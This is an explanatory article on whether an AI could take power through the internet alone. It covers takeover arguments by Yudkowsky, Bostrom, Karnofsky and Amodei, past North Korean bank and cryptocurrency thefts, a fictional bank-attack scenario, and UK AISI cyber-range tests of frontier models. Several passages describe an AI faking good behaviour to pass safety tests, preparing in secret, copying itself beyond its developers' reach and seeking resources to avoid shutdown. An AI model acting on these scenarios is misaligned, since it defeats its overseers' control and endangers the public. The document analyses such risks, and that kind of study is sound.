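# Whether a highly capable AI could gain power through the internet alone, and whether people could stop it

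## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

In a hypothetical AI takeover through the internet, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains lasting control over human affairs while acting only through computer networks. The system can write and run software, buy and sell things, and communicate with people, but it has no body, weapons or official position. Researchers and AI executives disagree about whether that would be enough and whether people would notice in time to stop it. Attacks on banks are the standard example, since a theft from a bank can happen entirely on computers. Banks also carry systemic risk, meaning that trouble at one institution or supplier can spread through the financial system.

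Digital access is the ability to send and receive data over ordinary networks, with no robot body or special privileges. Anyone who works from home has it, and so do many AI agents, which are AI systems that use software and online services to carry out tasks with many steps. Power is harder to define, but for a takeover it means a lasting ability to shape events against the wishes of others. Holding money or data for a while isn't enough, so a thief who drains a bank account and is jailed days later never had power in this sense.

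Writers have put the argument in many ways, but nearly every version rests on four premises:

1. The AI can model the world and plan well.
2. Digital access reaches money, machines and people.
3. The AI can turn money, machines and people into power.
4. Detection, containment or shutdown fails, or comes too late.

To reach machines without their owners' consent, an AI usually has to exploit a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do things they don't have permission to do. It can reach people just by talking to them or paying them.

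The last premise covers several different failures. Detection means noticing that an intrusion or unauthorised action is happening. Attribution means establishing who or what carried it out, and can come much later. Containment means keeping a system or an intrusion from spreading further. Shutdown means stopping every running copy of a system, or the machines and networks it depends on. Shutdown is especially hard with an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer cannot recall it.

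### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the first and oldest premise to the mathematician I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. This premise is about how intelligent a machine might become, not what it could do from inside a computer.

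In a draft chapter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) argued that intelligence produced both guns and money. He observed that people tend to think of intelligence as book learning, and so find it sensible to say that it is no match for a gun, or for money, "as if mice used money". Humans began with poor claws and teeth and ended up with tanks, and lions could not have predicted this from anything about early humans.

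In the finished chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky explained how an AI could affect the outside world. Signals in the brain travel at no more than about 150 metres per second, a half-millionth of the speed of light, so physics would allow a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would get through a year of thought every 31 seconds. At first it could act only as fast as human hands could work for it, so Yudkowsky expected it to spend its thinking time looking for the shortest path to fast tools of its own. Once it had them, events would run at its speed rather than ours. Yudkowsky's example was a speculative route through biotechnology that required an internet connection and at least one person whom the AI had paid, blackmailed or fooled. Yudkowsky imagined that it might take about a week, and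 admitted that the whole scenario was "strictly something I am thinking of". The engineering is unproven, but later writers kept the internet connection, the human helper and the difference in speed between the AI and people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom broke the argument into parts in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity. The AI could gain hardware, money and infrastructure by hacking, and supporters by manipulation. The takeover has four phases: researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself; the AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement; it prepares in secret while seeming harmless; and it acts openly once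 secrecy no longer matters. Bostrom thought that a single willing accomplice would probably be enough to get the AI through the secret phase.

Secrecy added to the argument by giving a reason why people would act too late. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. If we assume an AI has such an ability, the other three premises follow almost by definition, which makes the argument hard to fault but also hard to test.

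In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumed AIs with only roughly human abilities, each able to do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run still more copies on it. Karnofsky compared this to a planet of highly skilled humans, with a population similar to ours, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which most people would find alarming even if none of the attackers were a genius.

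This version replaces one large assumption, that an AI has a superhuman mind, with another, that the copies act together. Karnofsky stipulated this openly, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people kept building AIs that coordinated against them.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, turned the argument into a list of seven techniques: hacking, gaining money, persuading or coercing individuals, gaining wider social influence, developing technology, improving the AI's own capabilities, and acquiring the means of destruction. Under hacking, it says that hired security testers often manage to break into banks and energy grids. It counts stealing a large sum as already "a form of real-world power over humans", but the theft alone doesn't establish this if power has to last.

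It also tells two full stories. In one, a single AI passes every safety test because it can tell that good behaviour will get it released. Its makers connect it to the internet, the economy booms, and the AI secretly prepares a weapon that kills everyone. In the other, people lose control gradually as governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer complaints about the police instead of better policing. Correcting the systems gets harder each year until nobody can do it. These systems don't need to break in to anything, because people give them access and authority.

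Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They write that an internet connection "isn't much of a limitation", since an AI could pay people, trick them or simply ask them for help, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They give two early examples of AI systems influencing people. When OpenAI withdrew its chatbot model GPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back. Another AI system caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Both cases are evidence that people act on what AI systems produce, but a takeover would require an AI to steer people towards a goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that neither case involved that.

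The other restatement comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has inside knowledge and a commercial stake. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027: 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working hundreds of times faster than people. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that this country, if it chose to, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", and it might do so by building robots or by seizing infrastructure and devices that are already online. The scenario combines Yudkowsky's speed, Bostrom's superior ability and Karnofsky's numbers. Karnofsky took 2036 as a fairly early guess for the first such system. Amodei's forecast was earlier still, a year or two from January 2026 if progress continued at its recent pace, according to Axios'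 *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### What follows if a premise is weaker

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance, and each later one 80 per cent assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent. Yudkowsky warned in the 2008 chapter that people often find a story more convincing when details are added, even though each detail makes it less likely.

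Two considerations, however, strengthen the argument. There may be many ways to satisfy a single premise, and an AI that found one blocked could try another, so showing that one would fail does little to refute the premise. The premises also depend on each other, because an AI that plans better is more likely to find money, more likely to use it well, and harder to catch. The argument therefore has to be assessed separately for each level of ability, and a person can consistently reject it for one year's AI systems and accept it for the next year's.

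If the AI plans no better than a very gifted person, Yudkowsky accepted that the danger is "relatively mild", and his 2008 chapter rates a hostile AI as not much more of a threat than a hostile human genius. Karnofsky answers that there would be hundreds of millions of such AIs. If the AI is less capable than that, and loses track of long tasks or misjudges people, it could not take over on its own. The remaining dangers would be accidents and criminals using the AI as a tool.

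The second premise is weaker if digital access alone isn't enough to get money or computing power. Banks could require customers to appear in person, and companies that rent out computers could verify who is renting. An AI would then have to work through people at every step, and the argument would depend almost entirely on its ability to persuade them. Societies can also withdraw access. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about a trading program that gathered a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner close its electronic markets, and make buyers sign paper on a trading floor, than tolerate such dominance. That defence would be very expensive, but the reply shows how much digital wealth depends on other people continuing to honour it.

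The argument assumes that an AI could turn money and machines into power. If it couldn't, it would be only a rich thief or a saboteur. Critics have challenged this assumption most strongly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same summary, objected to the idea that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. Scott Aaronson's blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which shares its title with the book it discusses, gives a similar reaction to the passage in which an AI spreads across the internet, builds robot factories and then releases self-copying machines. Aaronson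 wrote that "there must be practical bottlenecks" that the story has not fully counted.

That is still a suspicion, and neither side has measurements to support its view. Researchers could estimate how long AIs would need to develop a given technology by specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they can operate. Almost nobody is doing this, according to the research group Epoch AI. Confident people on both sides therefore have less evidence about the step from digital access to power than about any other step in the argument.

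The fourth premise is about a race. The AI succeeds only if

time to gain power < time for people to notice + time for people to stop it.

If people stop the AI in time, the result is a serious crime or accident that the survivors can learn from. Yudkowsky assumes an AI that thinks a million times faster than people, so it needs very little time. Slower versions of the argument have to assume that people take longer to stop the AI, either because it acts in secret or because they are reluctant to switch off something useful. A reader commenting under the 80,000 Hours article doubts that a fast or a slow attempt would work. The reader argues that a fast attempt would contain mistakes, because knowledge comes from testing and nobody has ever practised subjugating all of humanity, while a slow one would give other AIs with other goals time to appear and interfere. Once people discovered the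 attempt, the reader expects an ordinary war in which the AI could not survive without electricity.

Karnofsky answered some of this. He says warning signs may well appear, but civil wars and revolutions have them too, and people still go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. On rival AIs, he says that the total strength of AIs relative to humans is what matters, provided that the AIs side with each other. The reader expects them to fight each other, while Karnofsky supposes that they cooperate. Neither offers evidence, though a good deal of the argument depends on which of them is right.

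### Ability, motive and misuse

People often confuse three questions in this debate: whether an AI could take power through the internet alone, whether it would try, and whether people would use one to do it. Each needs different evidence. Tests of skill help answer the first. The second depends on how companies train their systems and how those systems behave when they have a choice. The third is mostly about people, many of whom already want more power.

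Two of these questions concern different kinds of harm, loss of control and misuse. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, and loss of control is the event in which a system becomes rogue. Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system. Amodei lists the risk that AI systems develop goals of their own separately from misuse by small groups and misuse by large actors such as governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, likewise counts AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that fast progress would bring. Misuse also changes the argument's premises. A human partner has a legal identity and a bank account and can do physical work, which makes money and machines easier to get, but the police can arrest that person.

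Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is alarmed about AI, but in it he warned against assuming that an AI able to do something would want to do it. This mistake is called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the idea that a mind able to bake a cheesecake the size of a city would therefore bake one. Karnofsky set motive aside and argued that ability alone is reason enough to worry, since civilisation does not usually keep things around that could end it if they "tried". That is a sensible rule for engineers, but it gives no way to estimate how likely such an event is.

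The usual reason for expecting an AI to have a motive is the resource-seeking thesis, also called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and almost none can be reached by a system that has been switched off. An AI whose only task was to solve a very hard mathematical problem would therefore have reason to gather computers and keep itself running, even though nobody gave it those aims. The main objection is that this describes an ideal planner whose goal has no upper limit. People are seldom like that, and hardly anyone would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI with a modest goal, or one trained to keep within its instructions, might gain little from grabbing resources and risk a lot. The thesis describes what a certain kind of system would have reason to do, but doesn't establish whether companies are building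 that kind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

That complaint is partly fair about motive, because the systems in question mostly do not exist yet. Ability is easier to check, because human thieves have attacked banks through computer networks for decades, and investigators have recorded what they took, how much of it was recovered and how long it took anyone to notice.

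## Why are banks the usual example, and what do past thefts show?

Writers choose banks because money is easily exchanged for other things, such as computers, electricity and other people's work, often from sellers who never meet the buyer. An intruder who breaks into a factory's network controls one factory at best. Karnofsky's AIs would need money to rent hardware, and the AI in Yudkowsky's biotechnology story might need it to pay a helper.

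Banks also do most of their business over networks already. When one bank pays another, the two exchange messages and change the balances in their records. Unlike stealing gold, this doesn't require anyone to move a physical object, so someone with only digital access could in principle take part in every step.

The records work only while people trust them. A deposit is a bank's promise to pay, recorded in a database, and customers leave their money in the bank because they expect it to keep that promise. If enough customers doubted their balances and withdrew at once, even a sound bank could fail, and the banks it owed money to might follow. The example therefore appeals to people who worry about sabotage as well as to those who worry about theft. Financial authorities have also begun to issue their own warnings about AI.

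Besides theft, 80,000 Hours mentions investing, high-speed trading, selling products and gaining influence over wealthy people as ways for an AI to get rich. A theft has a victim who will go looking for the money, so an AI that could earn a few million dollars by selling software would have little reason to steal it. Bank theft may be the usual example partly because writers can point to real thefts, while nobody has yet seen an AI quietly build a fortune and use it against people.

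### Theft, extortion and disruption

An attacker can steal from a bank, extort it or disrupt it. Stolen money is useful only if the thief can keep it and find someone who will accept it. Extortion makes the victim pay or obey, but only while the victim believes the threat and has no better way out. Disruption brings in no money, but it helps the attacker if it stops people who were in the way.

American prosecutors accuse one group of theft, extortion and disruption. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer it describes as a member of a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government. The theft was from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The extortion was WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers for ransom in 2017 and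 badly affected Britain's National Health Service. The disruption was an attack on the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014, in retaliation for a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. The attackers damaged thousands of the studio's computers, stole confidential data and threatened its staff, so one attack can fall under more than one heading.

Extortion comes closest to the kind of power the takeover argument depends on, since it makes people act against their wishes. But it usually does so only once. A bank that pays a ransom doesn't keep taking the attacker's orders, and it will try to make sure that nobody can threaten it again. As examples of disruption, 80,000 Hours gives Stuxnet, a computer virus that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and a 2016 Russian attack that caused blackouts in Ukraine. Both had physical effects from a distance, but neither put the attackers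 in charge of anything.

### What thieves took, and what they kept

People ran all of the thefts described here. The oldest is the only one from a bank.

On 5 February 2016, thieves used fraudulent payment orders to take $81 million that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to most published accounts, they tried to take $951 million, so banks refused or returned about $870 million, or 91 per cent. Other figures circulate because people confuse different totals. The Justice Department's "at least $1 billion" covers attempts on several banks between 2015 and 2018. Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* (2021) puts the sum taken from Bangladesh at around $100 million, probably because another $20 million or so reached Sri Lanka before banks there sent it back.

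Bangladesh Bank noticed the theft within days, but that was too late to recover most of the $81 million, which had gone to the Philippines and from there to three casinos. The Philippine government recovered $15 million from the owner of one casino and returned it, according to a Bengali-language report by the news service bdnews24.com (2026). The other $66.4 million is still missing. The Bangladeshi police were due to give a court their findings on 25 November 2026, more than ten years after the theft, but again had nothing to submit. The judge postponed the date for the hundredth time, to 30 December.

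The Ronin Network is a cryptocurrency system built for players of the online game Axie Infinity. On 23 March 2022 thieves took 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 25.5 million of USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. Fortune (2022) valued the haul at about $622 million, while Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* gives roughly $625 million, a small difference explained by the changing price of ether. Ronin's operators discovered the theft six days later, and only because a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. They then stopped all deposits and withdrawals and promised that every user's money would be "recovered or reimbursed", though reimbursement would leave the thieves with the money. The FBI blamed North Korea in April. In September 2022 the analysis company Chainalysis announced that investigators had seized more than $30 million,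 about 5 per cent of the total.

Bybit, an exchange where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency, lost about $1.5 billion on or about 21 February 2025 and announced the theft the same day. Five days later, the FBI asked exchanges and other private companies to block transactions connected to the stolen money (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). By then the thieves had converted part of it into other digital currencies. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 4 per cent of the money was frozen. The theft accounted for about two-fifths of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency that thieves took in 2025, based on figures in Garcia (2025), *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*.

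The largest theft of 2026 up to September took more than $387 million from the exchange Bitget (Grigera Naón, 2026, *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*). Then, on 29 October, thieves stole far more from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026), by TRM Labs, a company that traces digital money for police forces and businesses, puts the loss at $6.36 billion and reports that most of it left in about 20 minutes. Binance was publicly discussing recovery by the next day, and the FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

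| Theft | Attempted | Taken | Time to detection | Blocked, frozen or recovered | Official attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016 | About $951 million | $81 million | Days | About $870 million refused or returned; $15 million recovered later | North Korean group; US charges filed June 2018 |
| Ronin Network, March 2022 | No separate figure | $622–625 million | Six days | More than $30 million seized by September 2022 | North Korea; FBI, about three weeks after the theft |
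| Bybit, February 2025 | No separate figure | About $1.5 billion | Same day | About 4 per cent frozen by April 2025 | North Korea; FBI, five days after the theft |
| Binance, October 2026 | No separate figure | About $6.3 billion | A day at most | Nearly $2.7 billion frozen | North Korea; FBI, two days after the theft |

The attributions are accusations that no court has tested at trial. North Korea rejects them, and its government has called the American claims "absurd slander", according to The Block's *North Korea blames 'reptile media' over reports of crypto theft* (2026).

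American officials acted quickly after the freeze on the Binance money, saying on 12 November that a court had authorised them to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it. The government then has to file a claim, and a judge decides who the rightful owner is (Associated Press, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026). The US Department of Justice announced such a claim, for over $1.1 billion, on 23 November (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). One official credited the department with halting "about half of this historic breach" (Greig, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, 2026). On TRM Labs' figures the frozen share is nearer 42 per cent, and frozen money isn't yet back with its owner, but this is still a far better result than Bybit's.

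### Why cryptocurrency is harder to get back

Only Bangladesh Bank has a separate figure in the table for the sum attempted, because the two kinds of payment work differently.

A bank transfer is a request for one bank to reduce a balance and another to increase one, sometimes with other banks in between. Staff at any of these banks can hold the payment, ask questions about it or refuse it. If it has already gone through, they can ask for the money back, and a court can order the receiving bank to cooperate. The receiving account is also in a name that the bank is supposed to have checked. These safeguards don't help much once the recipient has withdrawn the money, as happened in the Bangladesh theft. But the thieves in that case had to get every payment past several institutions, and most of the payments failed.

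Most cryptocurrencies have no bank or similar institution that can reverse a transfer. Many computers around the world keep copies of the same list of transactions, called a blockchain. They accept any transfer that carries a valid signature, which the sender makes with a private key, a secret number that works somewhat like a password. The software can check that the signature is mathematically correct, but not whether the person using the key is its owner or a thief. Once the network has recorded a transfer and added later ones on top, the money can be returned only if the person who now controls it sends it back, or if most of the people who run those computers agree to rewrite the shared record, which they hardly ever do.

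Companies do control some digital money, however. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually a dollar, and the company can normally freeze tokens it believes are stolen. Stablecoin issuers did much of the freezing after the Binance theft, with help from the Arbitrum Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over one blockchain network. According to TRM Labs, the thieves still held another $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer who could freeze them. So about a day after the theft, Binance's chances of recovering its money depended largely on which kind of asset it was in.

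Operators have also stopped an entire blockchain. In October 2022 an intruder created tokens worth about $570 million on BNB Chain, a network associated with Binance. The people who ran the network's computers suspended all transactions, and the intruder got away with only about $100 million, the news site Forkast reported. They could do this because they were a fairly small group and could agree quickly to stop. The suspension also kept everyone else from using the network until they restarted it, and a country that closed its electronic markets would face the same sort of disruption.

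### Two ways to read the record

People who find the takeover argument convincing can find a good deal of support in these cases. Intruders who never entered the building took very large sums, and the largest theft in 2026 was nearly 80 times the size of the one in 2016. Of the $6.36 billion that left Binance, others froze $2.7 billion, leaving almost $3.7 billion unfrozen. TRM Labs counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, worth $12.8 billion, and they continued through years of sanctions, criminal charges and public warnings. If people can do this, it seems odd to insist that a more capable AI could not.

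Five thefts, among them Ronin, Bybit and Binance, account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion. The other 95 average about $39 million each. That is plenty for a criminal gang, but an AI that needed billions would have to be lucky, patient or much better than the best human thieves.

Those who doubt the argument can point out that the biggest sums did not come from banks. CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026) reports that security experts called the Binance theft the "largest bank robbery in human history", but Binance isn't a bank. The difference between crypto and bank payments matters a great deal here, because in the one case where thieves had to request money through the banking system, it refused nine-tenths of what they asked for. None of these thefts brought down the financial system either. The $6 billion loss was a disaster for one very large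 company, but Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance said on 12 November, within about two weeks of the theft, that it had replaced everything its customers had lost.

Governments also pursue whoever commits a large theft, and they have become much faster at identifying the culprit. American prosecutors took 28 months to file charges over the Bangladesh Bank theft. The FBI took about three weeks to name a culprit for the Ronin theft, then five days for Bybit and two for Binance. Some of that speed must come from investigators having followed North Korean hackers for more than a decade and learned their habits, so an attacker with no history might take longer to identify.

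The pursuers have not stopped the thieves. American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok in 2018 over the Bangladesh Bank theft, and an indictment made public in 2021 named him and two other men. The thefts attributed to North Korea have since grown many times larger, and the country doesn't hand its hackers over. Park worked for a front company with offices in China and North Korea that prosecutors link to military intelligence. So although these intruders worked remotely, they had much more than digital access, because a government paid them, protected them and had uses for the money.

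American officials say that the stolen money helps pay for North Korea's weapons programme. If so, it has turned into lasting power, but for a state that already had an army, territory and weapons factories, which weakens the comparison with an AI acting alone. A rogue AI with the same billions would have none of these, and it would have to spend the money through companies that the FBI was asking to refuse it. On the other hand, police couldn't arrest it, and it wouldn't need to feed or house anyone. Past thefts don't show which of these differences matters more, because no thief so far has been in the AI's position.

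Known thefts are also a biased sample. The record leaves out thefts that victims never noticed and some that they kept quiet about, so it looks too reassuring. But failed attempts seldom make the news, which makes thieves look more successful than they are. The Bangladesh Bank theft is unusual in having a published figure for how much the thieves tried and failed to take.

### A scenario about American banks

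One published story shows how much has to go right for an AI that starts with bank theft. A company trains a model to make as much profit as possible for a small test business, and hardly watches it. The model finds that stealing from small banks makes more money than anything else it has tried. It copies itself onto another company's computers, and the copy begins a large attack on American banks. About 20 hours after the first theft, the developers notice something odd, and a couple of hours later they have the original switched off. They need eight more hours to persuade officials to shut down the copy. By then other copies are running in China, Iran and Europe, and foreign governments are unwilling to act. Two weeks after the start, the AI is designing robots to replace people.

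The delays are the most believable part of it. Twenty hours is a good deal less than the six days that Ronin's operators took, and the slow conversations between companies and governments sound about right. Some other steps have much less behind them:

- The early thefts simply succeed. No bank refuses a payment, asks for one back or freezes an account, although banks did refuse or return most of what the Bangladesh thieves requested.
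- An American bank spots an account that is growing suspiciously fast and says nothing, because the business is profitable. Banks have sometimes behaved this badly, but American law requires them to report suspicious activity, and the plot needs this one to keep quiet during a national emergency.
- The governments of China and Iran make deals with the AI, giving it computing power to use against the United States. North Korea's protection of its hackers shows that a state may shelter people who steal from its rivals. Those hackers work for the state, however, and a government would be taking a far bigger risk with an AI that had just escaped from its makers.
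- Money and computers turn into working robots within weeks. Nothing in the history of bank theft bears on this at all.

The author wrote the story to explore a few technical assumptions, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast. But the plot depends heavily on the first assumption, that the model is already "superhuman at hacking" before it steals anything. Researchers can now measure whether AI systems are anywhere near that level.

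## How capable are today's AI systems of such attacks?

Researchers measure hacking ability with cyber evaluations. They give a model a computer, a goal and a limit on how much work it may do, and record whether it succeeds. Some evaluations test a single skill, such as finding a vulnerability in software. Others place the model inside a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, where it must make its own plan, combine many steps and recover from failures.

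The most complete public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes 70 single-skill tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest require ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. A model gets five attempts at each task. The top level has only eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of that level's score.

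The ranges come closer to testing the abilities an AI would need for a takeover, because an AI that can find flaws but loses track of its plan after an hour won't complete a theft. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. When a model gets stuck partway, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether it lacked the technical skill or lost track of its plan.

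### Results on simulated networks

No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so that month in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished it in two of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on expert-level single-skill tasks GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent, Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 only a month before GPT-5.5. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and had also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed.

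Both networks were small and barely defended, and AISI had left a way through for the model to find. The institute therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices, and has no planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

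| Model | Released | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Results in May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Results in May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
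| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on the test was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in the headline is the fastest single run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared this run with the five months people had spent building the test. Neither figure measures how long skilled human intruders would take to pass it, so the result doesn't show that the models are "superhuman at hacking", as the AI in the bank story was.

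The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI found that they treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. The institute had never seen a model do this in its ranges. Defenders can prepare for known techniques much more easily than for ones an intruder invents on the spot.

Price also matters, especially for Karnofsky's version of the argument, in which an AI runs a very large number of copies of itself. North Korea's smaller cryptocurrency thefts averaged about $39 million. At $168 a run, one such theft would pay for more than 200,000 runs. A real network would probably cost more to attack than a simulated one, perhaps far more, but computing bills are unlikely to stop an attacker.

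AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR, a non-profit research group, calculates that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months for software engineering since late 2024, and AISI's estimates for cyber tasks are close to that. At that rate, the length grows about sevenfold in a year (2 to the power of 12/4.2), for example from one hour to seven. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that if AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model may process, success rates would rise so high that AISI could no longer calculate task length reliably.

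On its own scale, OpenAI gives the top cyber rating, Critical, to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September it said that Astra had, and that it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating.

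An outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was less clear-cut. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on network attack tasks and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52 per cent on evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI, however, described Zero Energy as hardened, and Astra beat it every time. The two findings can both be right, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the testers used different targets, but a bank could not learn from either whether its own network was hardened enough.

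### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI accepts that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The earlier ranges were easier still, because a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. This is a large omission because the argument's fourth premise is that people fail to notice in time. Evasion is also the one Irregular score that barely changed.

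AISI also made a mistake when it set up the range, giving the models more access to internal systems than it intended. Although they had no passwords, they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold. The next version will test the intended and actual starting points separately. Zero Energy's network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access at any point.

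The simulations also omit the controls on payments. A thief who has taken over a bank's computers still has to get another institution to accept a payment, which these ranges don't test. The people who robbed Bangladesh Bank succeeded at everything a cyber range measures, but most of their payments still failed. High scores on ranges are good evidence that an AI could get as far as sending payment orders, but almost no evidence about whether the payments would go through.

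These omissions mostly make the tests easier than real life. But AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model might do better with more time or better instructions, and even GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy eventually. The scores are a minimum for what the models can do in the tests, but they don't establish a minimum for what the models could do against a real company with staff watching for attacks.

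AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy scores are therefore a poor guide to misuse of the public version, but a better guide to loss of control, because a rogue AI that had moved to other computers would have escaped its developer's monitoring and account checks. Its only remaining safeguard would be any reluctance produced by its training.

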